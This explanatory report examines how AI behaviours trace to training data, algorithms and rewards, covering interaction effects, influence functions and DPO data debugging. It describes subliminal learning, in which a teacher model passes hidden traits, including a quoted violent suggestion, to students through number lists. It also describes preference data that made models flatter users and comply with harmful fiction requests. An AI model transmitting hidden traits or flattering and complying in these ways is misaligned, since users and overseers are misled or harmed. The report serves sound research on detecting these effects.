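Together the changes add 38 points. An engineer who introduces the data first sees a rise of 2 points, then a rise of 36 when the reward arrives, and may well blame the reward. A colleague who introduces the reward first sees a rise of 4, then 34, and blames the data. Both have measured correctly. The disagreement comes from the interaction, which is

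40 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 32 points

Baines and colleagues used this calculation for their cheese experiment. Of the 38 points, the data alone produce 2, the reward alone produces 4, and the other 32 appear only when both are present.

The size of an interaction depends on whether effects are expected to add or multiply. The data alone double the rate of flattery from 2% to 4%, and the reward alone triples it to 6%. With both, the rate would be 8% if the effects add and 12% if they multiply. A result of 12% would therefore be an interaction of 4 points on the additive scale and zero on the multiplicative scale. A rate of 40% is well above both predictions, so it is an interaction on either scale.

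The table also shows why Lewontin called the analysis of variance local. Suppose three companies each train many chatbots and assign the new data independently of the new reward. All three get exactly the rates in the table. They differ only in how many chatbots receive each change.

| Chatbots with new data | Chatbots with new reward | Variance due to data | Variance due to reward | Variance due to interaction |
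|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 84% | 7% |

A statistician at the second company would report that flattery is mostly due to data, and one at the third would report that it is mostly due to reward. In each company, the cause that varies less accounts for less of the variance, and because it is almost always present, the other cause looks more powerful.

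Lewontin also warned that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. At the first company, the variance in how often chatbots flatter is 245 squared percentage points. If that company gave every chatbot the new reward, half would flatter 6% of the time and half 40%, and the variance would rise to 289.

### Shapley shares

An investigator who still wants a single share for each cause can average over the possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players. In the example, the data get 2 points in one order and 34 in the other, an average of 18. The reward gets 36 and 4, an average of 20.

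The rule has advantages. The shares always add up to the total change, here 38 points, and they don't depend on the order in which the causes were changed. A cause that never makes any difference gets nothing, and two causes that always make the same difference get equal shares. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets these conditions if, when two games are combined, each cause's share must also be the sum of its shares in the separate games. For an engineer with twenty possible causes and a limited budget, Shapley shares can be a sensible way to decide which to investigate first.

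But with two causes the rule splits the interaction in half. The data gets 18 points, its own 2 plus 16 from the interaction, and the reward gets 20, its own 4 plus the other 16. If the four rates had instead been 2% with neither change, 20% with the data, 22% with the reward and 40% with both, there would have been no interaction, but the Shapley shares would still have been 18 and 20. Removing the new data from the finished system would lower flattery to 22% in this case and to 6% in the original one, and an engineer could not tell from the shares which result to expect.

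The shares also depend on how the investigator counts the causes. Suppose the new data in the original example came in two files, and neither file had any effect without the other. Treating each file as a separate cause gives each one about 11.7 points and the reward about 14.7. The data as a whole now have the larger share, at about 23.3 points, whereas the reward had the larger share before, even though the training is the same.

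### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a teacher model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers that the teacher wrote. They called this *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic procedure. Researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. They ask this model, the teacher, for something unrelated, such as the next numbers in a sequence, and filter out any answer that refers to the trait. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining answers, without the instruction, and ask it about its favourite animal. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls more than 60%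 of the time, compared with 12% without such training. The article's title quotes a student that had picked up a more worrying trait in the same way.

The numbers had this effect mainly on students that shared the teacher's starting model. Cloud and colleagues found no comparable transfer between models that started from different random parameters. So the dataset's effect depended heavily on which model was trained on it, and someone inspecting only the numbers would have found nothing about owls.

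They also gave a mathematical reason to expect this, which a simplified version can convey. Let the shared starting parameters be θ₀ and the teacher's parameters θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that made it love owls. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by roughly *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how fast each output changes with each parameter. The student starts at θ₀. If it takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, with learning rate η, its parameters move by

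step = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

To check whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, take the product of this step with Δ:

Δ · step = η|*J*Δ|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so whatever the input is, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. Even if the input is a list of numbers, this movement may give the student some preference for owls. The guarantee does not hold for a student that starts with different parameters, because its *J* is different and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the preference for owls.

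The argument covers one small training step in which the student receives the teacher's full output, which for a language model is a probability for every token. Ordinary fine-tuning takes many steps and gives the student only the tokens the teacher picked. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats transfer as unsurprising with full probabilities and asks why it also happens without them. Part of the answer is rare *divergence tokens*, which occur where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that leaving these tokens out of training mostly stops the transfer.

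In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, and that fine-tuning a student on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. The same direction represents different things in different networks, which would explain why the numbers mainly affect models closely related to the teacher. A direction that helped a model predict its own trait-influenced numbers could make it worse at predicting another model's.

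### Is a shared starting model necessary?

"The same model" covers several things, including starting parameters, pretraining text and the order of that text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied them separately. The researchers mostly used language models with 160 million parameters, and measured how much more probability a student gave to the teacher's favourite animal than a control student did. The control student was trained on numbers from an ordinary model. They repeated this with many training settings. Two published models that supposedly had different starting parameters turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers trained replacements.

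| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting parameters are therefore not necessary, though they made a large difference in these models. Calculated from the medians, the interaction between starting parameters and data order is 35.3 − 6.0 − 1.9 + 0.8 = 28.2 points, out of a total difference of 34.5. This is only a rough indication, because the medians cover only the students that beat every control. There were also extreme cases far from the medians, including a student that gained 61.1 points from a teacher with which it shared neither starting parameters nor data order.

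The pattern did not hold in another model family, OLMo, where the researchers varied the pretraining text instead of its order. The median gain was 9.6 points between copies of the same model, 2.1 between models that shared only their starting parameters, 3.4 between those that shared only the text, and 2.5 between those that shared neither. The way these causes interact therefore depends on the model family.

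Tang and colleagues also tested which property of the numbers transmitted the preference. They replaced each number with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number, which destroyed any pattern in the sequences. This kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer in the 160-million-parameter models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Some of the influence therefore came from a simple property of the data, the frequency of each number, although different models responded to it to different degrees.

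Researchers also disagree about the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent failed to transfer traits and concluded that training needed an optimiser such as Adam. Tang and colleagues got plain gradient descent to work by using a much higher learning rate. The importance of the optimiser therefore depended on the range of learning rates compared, which is the kind of problem Lewontin described.

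The teacher may be unnecessary. In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers. They estimated which numbers would push a model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite, then left selected numbers out of the loss. This changed the models' answers about their favourite animal. The best numbers to leave out differed between models, and even between runs of one training recipe with different seeds or data orders. Because the same number could push one model towards elephants and another away from them, no one could plausibly find a preference for elephants in the numbers alone.

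Student models don't always learn exactly the trait their teacher was told to have. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teacher models favourite colours, cities and animals. They found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise a student's probability of saying "green" more than its probability of saying "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. An investigator who measured only the trait named in the instruction would have underestimated the data's effect.

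Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences in small or medium-sized models. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports the effect in models that handle both images and text, where it grew stronger as students trained on more of the teacher's output.

### Where the categories run together

Lewontin could tell a fly's genes from its temperature, but the line between data, algorithm and feedback is partly a matter of convention. In the texture-bias experiments, for example, the training program cropped the pictures at random. An engineer could save every cropped picture, then train on the saved pictures in the same order with the cropping switched off. The resulting model would be identical, but the cropping would now count as part of the data instead of the algorithm.

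Data order can also be classed as either data or algorithm. It counts here as part of the algorithm, because a program usually shuffles the examples. But a developer who saves texts about AI for the end of pretraining has chosen the order for its content, and could supply the whole sequence as one fixed file. Similarly, a developer can include a sentence twice, which changes the data, or include it once and double its weight in the loss, which changes the algorithm. The two changes have exactly the same effect if the optimiser adds up the loss over the whole dataset at every step.

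Subliminal learning depends on the student's starting model, which is hard to classify as either training data or learning algorithm. Someone fine-tuning the student can treat its starting parameters as a given part of the learning procedure, while someone studying its whole history would trace them to a random seed and an enormous body of pretraining text.

When a model is trained on text written by another model, its training data depend on the other model's own data, algorithm and feedback. This is true of a list of numbers that a teacher model writes for a student, and of the goblins in GPT-5.5's example answers. Replacing one teacher with another therefore changes several possible causes at once, even though only the student's data are different.

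In on-policy distillation, a common training method, the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. These probabilities depend on the student's outputs, so they are feedback by the definition used here. But they also work much like example answers, since they show which tokens the student should prefer, and most engineers would probably think of them as data. Tang and colleagues found that animal preferences spread this way too, although they had screened animal references out of the text.

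When a system helps to create its own later data, the categories change together over time. In 1983 Lewontin described organisms and their environments with a pair of equations, which Shen and Feldman reproduce:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*)

Here *O* is the organism and *E* its environment, and each affects how the other changes. If *O* is instead a crime-prediction program and *E* the police records, the equations describe the urn of red and blue balls. After a few rounds, the records are partly a product of the program, so there is no clear answer to whether the program or the records caused today's patrols. An investigator can still ask what would have happened if the urn had started with 50 red balls instead of 80. That question makes sense however unclear the categories are, because it is about a particular change. The example of the two files showed that the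 same is not true of assigning each cause a share.

### Interaction as an empirical matter

Someone who still wants to assign shares can reply that this shows only that interactions are possible, and that whether a given pair of causes interacts has to be measured. If the interaction is small, changing the order hardly affects the result, the Shapley shares are close to the separate effects, and it is useful to know that data contributed 30 points and the reward 5. In five of the twelve cheese comparisons, Baines and colleagues could not distinguish the interaction from zero, so adding the separate effects would have been a reasonable approximation.

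Lewontin anticipated part of this reply, objecting that an analysis restricted to a narrow range usually underestimates the interaction over the whole range. The three companies illustrate his point. They share the same table of rates, but the interaction accounts for 26% of the variance at one and only 7% or 8% at the others. So a small interaction is good evidence about the conditions an investigator has tested, but weaker evidence about a larger model or a different reward.

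However, he was writing about people, and he noted that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because researchers cannot raise the same genotype in a variety of environments. Engineers can train the same algorithm on as many datasets as they can afford. They can therefore fill in all four cells of a two-by-two table of algorithms and datasets, whereas a human geneticist can only study the combinations that already exist.

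The number of training runs required limits this advantage. Ten possible causes with two settings each make 1,024 combinations, before any are repeated with different seeds. Testing the causes one at a time and in pairs takes only 56 combinations, but it will miss an effect that occurs only when three causes are present together, like the two files and the reward.

Interactions can also be orderly enough to predict. Tang and colleagues trained students from many checkpoints of a model on numbers from teachers made from many checkpoints of the same model. They found that the transfer was roughly

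transfer = teacher factor × student factor

with a correction for how close the two checkpoints were. This explained 90% to 97% of the variation in pairs they had held back from the calculation. If either factor is zero nothing passes to the student, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the transfer came from the teacher and how much from the student. Yet a researcher who knows both factors can predict the result for a pair that nobody has tried.

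To repair a system, an engineer usually needs to predict the effect of a change and does not need to divide responsibility into shares. For the chatbot that flatters 40% of the time, removing the new data would lower the rate to 6%, and removing the new reward would lower it to 4%. These reductions of 34 and 36 points add up to 70, far more than the 38 points the two changes introduced, so they cannot be shares of that increase. Each is still a correct prediction of what one repair would achieve.

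## Can a behaviour be traced to particular training examples?

An engineer who has decided that the data are responsible for a chatbot's flattery still has to find the examples that caused it. The exact way to test one example is to retrain the model without it and measure how the behaviour changes. Researchers call this *leave-one-out retraining*, and they call the change the example's *influence*. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes retraining as the gold standard but says it requires too much computation for large networks. A dataset of 260,000 examples would need 260,000 extra runs. At an hour each, that is about 30 years on one machine, and pretraining datasets are far larger. Researchers in *training data attribution* try to estimate influence without all this retraining.

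### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied an old formula from statistics to modern machine learning. The formula assumes that the average loss over the *n* training examples is shaped like a bowl, and that training has found the parameters θ̂ at the bottom.

The slope at the bottom is zero. If an engineer gives example *z* a little extra weight ε, the bottom moves to the point where

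(1/*n*) Σ ∇*L*(*zᵢ*, θ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0

The symbol ∇*L*(*z*, θ) stands for the gradient of the loss on *z*. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

*H*(dθ/dε) + ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) = 0

Here *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. So dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂). Every example starts with a weight of 1/*n*, and removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*:

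change in θ ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

To get the effect on a particular output, the investigator multiplies this change by the gradient of whatever they are measuring, such as the loss on a test question. An example scores highly if it has a large gradient in a direction that strongly affects the loss on the test question and along which the training loss curves only gently.

A model with one parameter shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the model must predict 2, 4 and 9 with a single guess θ, and its loss on each number *z* is ½(θ − *z*)². It learns the mean, θ̂ = 5. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 changes the guess by −4/3, or −1.33. The true change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3. The formula underestimates the change because it calculates the slope with the 9 still in the data and extends it in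 a straight line. With *n* examples, the true change is (θ̂ − *z*)/(*n* − 1), whereas the formula gives (θ̂ − *z*)/*n*. The formula therefore gives two thirds of the true change for three examples and 99.9% of it for a thousand.

Koh and Liang checked the formula on handwritten digits. For a simple classifier whose loss really is bowl-shaped, they removed the 500 examples with the largest estimates one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. They also tested a convolutional network, but continued training from the finished parameters instead of starting again. That is an easier test, because a fresh run might have settled on a different solution.

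The estimates also picked out examples that a search for similar images would miss. One training image of a 7 made the classifier less likely to recognise another 7, because the two were so different as inputs.

Language models violate both assumptions, since their loss has many low points and training usually stops before reaching any of them. The formula also needs the inverse of the Hessian, which has a billion billion entries for a model with a billion parameters. Koh and Liang avoided writing the matrix out by calculating only its products with particular vectors, but this is still slow for a large model.

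### Cheaper estimates

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, drops the Hessian and follows the training run instead. One step of plain gradient descent on example *z* moves the parameters by −η∇*L*(*z*, θ), where η is the learning rate. The step therefore lowers the loss on a test question by roughly η times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products at saved checkpoints:

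score = Σ η ∇*L*(*z*, θ*ₜ*) · ∇*L*(test, θ*ₜ*)

Suppose the one-parameter model currently guesses 3, the learning rate is 0.1 and the test value is 8. Training on the 9 moves the guess to 3.6. TracIn estimates that the test loss falls by 0.1 × 6 × 5 = 3, and the actual fall is 2.82.

The score describes what an example contributed during the run, which can differ from the effect of leaving it out, since later examples might have taught the same thing. But it preserves information about timing. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that influence functions, which use only the finished model, cannot distinguish the effect of pretraining examples from that of fine-tuning examples.

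Andrew Ilyas and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in 2022 with *datamodels*. They retrained many times on random subsets of the data, then fitted a regression that predicts the model's output from the list of examples it was trained on:

predicted output = *b* + Σ *wᵢ* × (1 if example *i* was included, 0 if not)

The weight *wᵢ* is the estimated influence of example *i*. Each run leaves out many examples at once, so it provides some information about all of them, and averaging over runs reduces the effect of the random seed. But a good fit can require training thousands of models, which rules the method out for large language models.

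TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, needs far fewer models. It approximates the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their values at the end of training. The result is close to the simple classifier for which the influence formula worked. TRAK describes each example by its gradient and uses a random projection to compress the gradient's millions of numbers into a few thousand, while roughly preserving the products the formula needs. It then averages the results over several trained models.

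In the same year, Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a curvature approximation called EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have two million in total. The approximation made the calculation possible for large models, but that does not show that the results are accurate.

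### Testing estimates against real retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS. An investigator removes a random 1% of the training set, retrains, records the change in the loss on a test question, and repeats this with perhaps 300 different subsets. The investigator then predicts each change by adding up the scores the method gave the removed examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, averaged over the test questions. An LDS of 1 means the predictions ranked all the changes correctly, and an LDS near 0 means they were no better than guesses.

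The score ignores the size of the changes. In the example with 2, 4 and 9, the influence formula gets a perfect LDS even though it underestimates every change by a third. The score is also based on random removals. If a thousand training examples mention goblins, removing a random 1% of the data takes out about ten of them and leaves about 990. A high LDS therefore shows that a method can predict the effect of small random removals, but an engineer who wants to delete all the goblins needs to know the effect of removing all thousand examples.

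By this measure, most methods had done poorly on neural networks. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compared their new method of the same name with two older ones, TRAK and EK-FAC. On a network that classifies small photographs, MAGIC scored 0.96 when they removed 1% of the data, compared with about 0.25 for the older methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than chance.

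MAGIC fixes the random seed, so that the finished model depends only on the weight of each training example. Training is a long chain of small updates, so MAGIC can use the chain rule from calculus to carry the derivative of a test loss backwards through every update and add up what each example contributed. This gives the exact derivative that Koh and Liang's formula approximates, and it doesn't require the training loss to be bowl-shaped or training to have reached a minimum.

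MAGIC precisely predicts how one specific run would have gone with slightly different data, but an engineer planning the next model, with a new seed, wants to know the average over runs. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest repeating the calculation with several seeds, but each calculation covers only one test question and takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

The method also requires smooth training, where a small change in an example's weight changes the slope only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. Even the exact slope becomes less useful as more data are removed, because the real effect curves away from a straight line.

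### Attribution for many outputs at once

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, a method that reduces the computation needed for many test questions. One backward pass can handle a weighted sum of questions as easily as a single question, so SPELL chooses a limited number of sums and uses them to estimate the influence of every training example on every question. The table gives the LDS for 500 test questions with 1% of the training examples removed.

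| Backward passes | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

The bottom right figure is close to perfect, but the language model had only 92 million parameters. The researchers also traced its behaviour only to the fine-tuning data, which was 2,048 passages from simple children's stories, and not to the pretraining data. Each test concerned the loss on a single token, which is much narrower than a tendency to flatter people.

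Their results also show that an estimate can be accurate overall but inaccurate for individual questions. With 100 passes on the image classifier, MAGE, another of their methods, estimated the complete table of influences with a relative error of 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL, but its LDS was lower, at 0.34 compared with 0.45. The overall error depends mainly on the few questions with very large influences, while the LDS counts every question equally.

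The trick with weighted sums is useful for studying behaviour because a behaviour is an average over inputs. To find which examples raised the probability of "goblin" across a thousand prompts, an investigator could, in principle, average those probabilities and run one backward pass. This is harder when a judge has to read a whole conversation to recognise the behaviour, because the judge's verdict on a sampled answer doesn't vary smoothly with the parameters.

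### Differences between runs

Two runs on the same data can produce different models, as the hundred copies of BERT did, and these differences may be much larger than the effect of one example. Suppose that removing an example raises a test loss by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. An investigator would learn almost nothing about the example's effect by comparing one run with it to one run without it. To measure the effect with a standard error of 0.0005, they would need about 80,000 runs with the example and another 80,000 without it.

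*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that noise in retraining explains some of the apparent failures of influence functions. A tiny predicted change will disagree with the change measured from a single noisy retraining, even when the prediction is right on average. The paper proposes predicting how the whole distribution of trained models would change if an example were removed from the training data.

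Measuring how much retrained models' predictions vary can identify influential examples that an average would hide. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely shifted the average but made the retrained models disagree much more. Removing certain handwritten digits also made a classifier more consistent from run to run. Spread is important for rare failures because a batch of text that makes one chatbot in twenty hostile, and the other nineteen slightly friendlier, could leave average friendliness unchanged.

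Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, differentiating through a long training run gives nearly the same answer as the influence function. The proof allows a loss with many low points, so the influence function may be better founded than its original assumptions suggest. In a test on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two calculations rose to about 90% late in training. A network that small can be trained until its loss stops falling, but large language models usually aren't.

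### Where single examples mislead

Influence estimates can be wrong for reasons other than noise. In 2021 Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that they were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises an explanation that Bae and colleagues offered a year later, that the usual calculation can track something other than leave-one-out retraining. Roughly, it estimates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one example less well while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to where they were. That is a reasonable thing to estimate, but a network trained from scratch without the example could end up with very different parameters and predictions.

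*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. It compares deleting influential examples, giving the same examples more weight, and rewriting the answers in them. An estimate that predicts the effect of one of these changes well may not predict the effects of the others.

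Even exact leave-one-out retraining can miss the combined influence of redundant examples. Suppose ten web pages state the same fact, and each gives a model an independent 50% chance of learning it. The model learns the fact with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Removing any one page lowers this to 99.8%, so each page has an influence score of about a tenth of a percentage point. The ten scores add up to about one point, but removing all ten pages lowers the probability by 99.9 points. An investigator who looked at the scores would conclude that none of the pages mattered, even though the model learned the fact entirely from them.

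A training example can also influence a model without containing what the model learned. In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google searched a pretraining collection of more than 160 billion tokens for the sources of facts that an 8-billion-parameter model had learned. Their gradient-based method was best at finding text that affected the model's answers, but a keyword search was better at finding text that stated the facts. Some of the influential passages only made a kind of answer more likely, for instance by mentioning common names. A passage about other people born in Paris could make a model more likely to answer "Paris" when asked where someone was born, whether or not that was correct. The results of the two kinds of search became more similar as models and datasets grew.

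*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that the pretrained OLMo 3 7B, when asked to choose a sauce, chose ketchup 72% of the time and pesto 5%. By the end of preference training, it chose pesto 67% of the time and ketchup 6%. To find the source of the model's favourite brands, the researchers searched 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice in 26 product categories. The preferred answer named the model's chosen brand only three times. The brand preferences presumably came from something less direct that a search for brand names would not find, such as the preferences of the models that had judged the answers. In a related model with a single judge, GPT-4o, preference training moved the brand choices towards GPT-4o's own by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14.

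Feedback adds another difficulty, because removing an early example from reinforcement learning also changes the answers the model writes later and the rewards they earn. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* argues that these later changes are part of the example's effect. A method that treats the recorded answers as fixed will miss these changes.

### Tracing behaviour in open preference data

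Studying groups of examples avoids some of these problems. Removing a thousand related examples has a larger effect than removing one, so the effect is easier to distinguish from noise, and duplicates in the same group are removed together. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, describes a study in which Matlin and Chakraborty use influence functions on OLMo 3 and add up the estimates for whole kinds of writing, such as literary or technical text, to see which support a given ability. This is possible because Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so an investigator can check that a document was in the training set.

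The interpretability company Goodfire has used the same openness to study *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Each DPO training item consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The answer pairs are fixed before training, so this report counts them as training data.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines why OLMo 2 7B, after DPO, began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The dataset's creators had built its 378,341 pairs by collecting answers from 20 language models and using GPT-4o to grade them. To find the pairs responsible, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. According to Goodfire, retraining without the flagged pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% with no loss of general performance.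 Once trained, the probe also outperformed gradient-based attribution at a tenth of the cost.

This is much stronger evidence than a list of high scores, because the researchers removed the examples and trained the model again. They also kept the flagged pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers, which produced a larger reduction in the behaviour, 78%. Swapping the labels also trains the model to refuse, so this doesn't mean the pairs caused 78% of the behaviour. Each test needed a complete new DPO run, so the researchers tested only one behaviour thoroughly.

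Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what DPO would do before running it. Their main experiments used the language model Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, Ai2's open collection of about 260,000 preference pairs. They passed the pairs through the model and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to split the model's internal activity into features people can often recognise, such as refusals or religious language. They looked for groups of pairs in which a feature was more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset. If a feature was unusually common in the preferred answers, they predicted that DPO would make it more common in the model's own answers.

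Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (an R² of 0.9). For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, the figure was 58%, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test was fairly easy, though, because it used prompts from Dolci and measured the changes with the same kind of features as the predictions. An R² of 0.9 on new prompts, with people judging the answers, would be stronger evidence.

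The method was most useful for finding behaviour that nobody would have thought to test. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The preferred answers wrote the scene in detail, while the rejected ones were polite refusals, and after DPO the model complied with these requests. Other clusters taught the model to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, or to add links on sensitive topics, almost all of which led to pages that did not exist. A test of general sycophancy had shown almost no change, because the flattery was concentrated in the physics prompts.

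More seriously, DPO on Dolci made models more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction. Ai2 reports that the researchers traced part of this change in OLMo to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected answer refused. Goodfire reports that training on a corrected dataset kept the general improvements without the loss of safety. The fixes for invented links and flattery about physics only partly worked.

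Bhalla and colleagues also planted a behaviour whose source they knew. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to include goblins, and added preference pairs that favoured goblins for 5% of the DPO prompts. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. Each of four changes to training greatly reduced these mentions: removing the relevant tokens, penalising goblins in the objective, shifting the model's internal activity, and adding an instruction that asked for goblins, so that the model would associate them with the instruction. Removing individual tokens worked less well for broader traits such as cheerfulness, probably because cheerfulness isn't confined to a few words.

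A fix can work without showing what caused the behaviour. If removing a set of examples removes the behaviour, those examples were at least part of the cause. But a penalty in the objective could suppress goblins wherever they came from. Goodfire sells a product built on this method, so an independent replication would be valuable, and the public data make one possible.

### The same examples under another algorithm

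How much a training example influences a model depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data, so an attribution score applies only to a particular combination of the two. For example, a model that fits a single value to the numbers 2, 4 and 9 will predict their mean, 5, if it minimises squared error, and their median, 4, if it minimises absolute error. Changing the 9 to 90 raises the mean to 32 but leaves the median at 4.

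Harshay Shah and colleagues introduced ModelDiff in 2022 to compare learning algorithms. They fit datamodels for two algorithms trained on the same dataset. For each test image, this gives two lists of weights, showing how much each training example matters under each algorithm. They subtract what the lists have in common and look for patterns in the remainder that recur across many test images. A person then inspects the images that best fit a pattern and guesses what feature they share.

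In one of their comparisons, the algorithms differed only in whether they used data augmentation, which also had a large effect on texture bias. The pattern suggested that networks trained with augmentation relied more on spider webs to recognise spiders. To test this, the researchers added a web to other pictures. This made the networks trained with augmentation more likely to answer "spider", and had much less effect on those trained without it. Both groups were trained on the same photographs of spiders in webs, but augmentation changed what they learned from them.

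An investigator therefore can't assume that scores calculated with a small model apply to a large one, or to one trained with a different optimiser. They may well apply in practice, since models trained on the same text have a lot in common, but the investigator would need to check.

### Testing attribution at full scale

There is still no test of whether an attribution method can find the pretraining documents responsible for a behaviour in a large language model. MAGIC's predictions are nearly perfect, but they cover only fine-tuning and losses on single questions. Goodfire's experiments examine real behaviour in models people use, but only in preference training. Dai and colleagues removed selected sentences and retrained from scratch, but they used grammar tests and models of 67 million parameters.

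Such a test would start by measuring several behaviours as rates over many prompts. Before any retraining, researchers would use the attribution method to identify the documents responsible for each behaviour and predict how much removing them would change its rate. For each behaviour, they would then remove those documents, retrain from scratch with several seeds, and compare the results with runs in which they removed random documents of the same length and type. Five behaviours and three seeds would require 33 runs: 15 without the selected documents, 15 without random ones, and three with all the data. Researchers should also vary the number of documents they remove, because removing a few could have little effect if similar ones remain.

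Nobody is likely to pay for 33 runs of a frontier model. Runs of smaller models, say with 100 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, would at least show whether the predictions get better or worse with size. Researchers could also plant documents with a known effect. This would cost less, since they would know the right answer without removing anything, but planted text may be easier to find than the scattered sources of a behaviour that arose naturally.

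A less demanding standard is also defensible. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how useful it is for decisions about pretraining, and that its distinctive use is explanation. A developer choosing which of two collections of web pages to leave out may not need an accurate score for every page. They need the method to pick the right collection more often than an alternative that needs less compute, such as training a small model on each. Testing this would take far fewer large training runs than checking the score of every page.

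## Does reward create a behaviour or strengthen one already present?

Suppose a model mentions goblins in one answer in ten thousand before reinforcement learning and in one in ten afterwards. People who credit feedback will point to the thousandfold increase. People who credit pretraining will reply that the model had already learned the word and the sort of joke it belongs in, and that the reward only made it use the word more often. Both sides can accept these measurements, but they disagree about what the same reward would have done to a model with different pretraining, and about whether an engineer who studied the checkpoint before reinforcement learning could have predicted the increase.

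Researchers have mostly debated this question using mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. This training raises scores a great deal, but it is much less clear how much of the improvement is new ability.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with several different reward rules and kept everything else the same. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

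| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 points |
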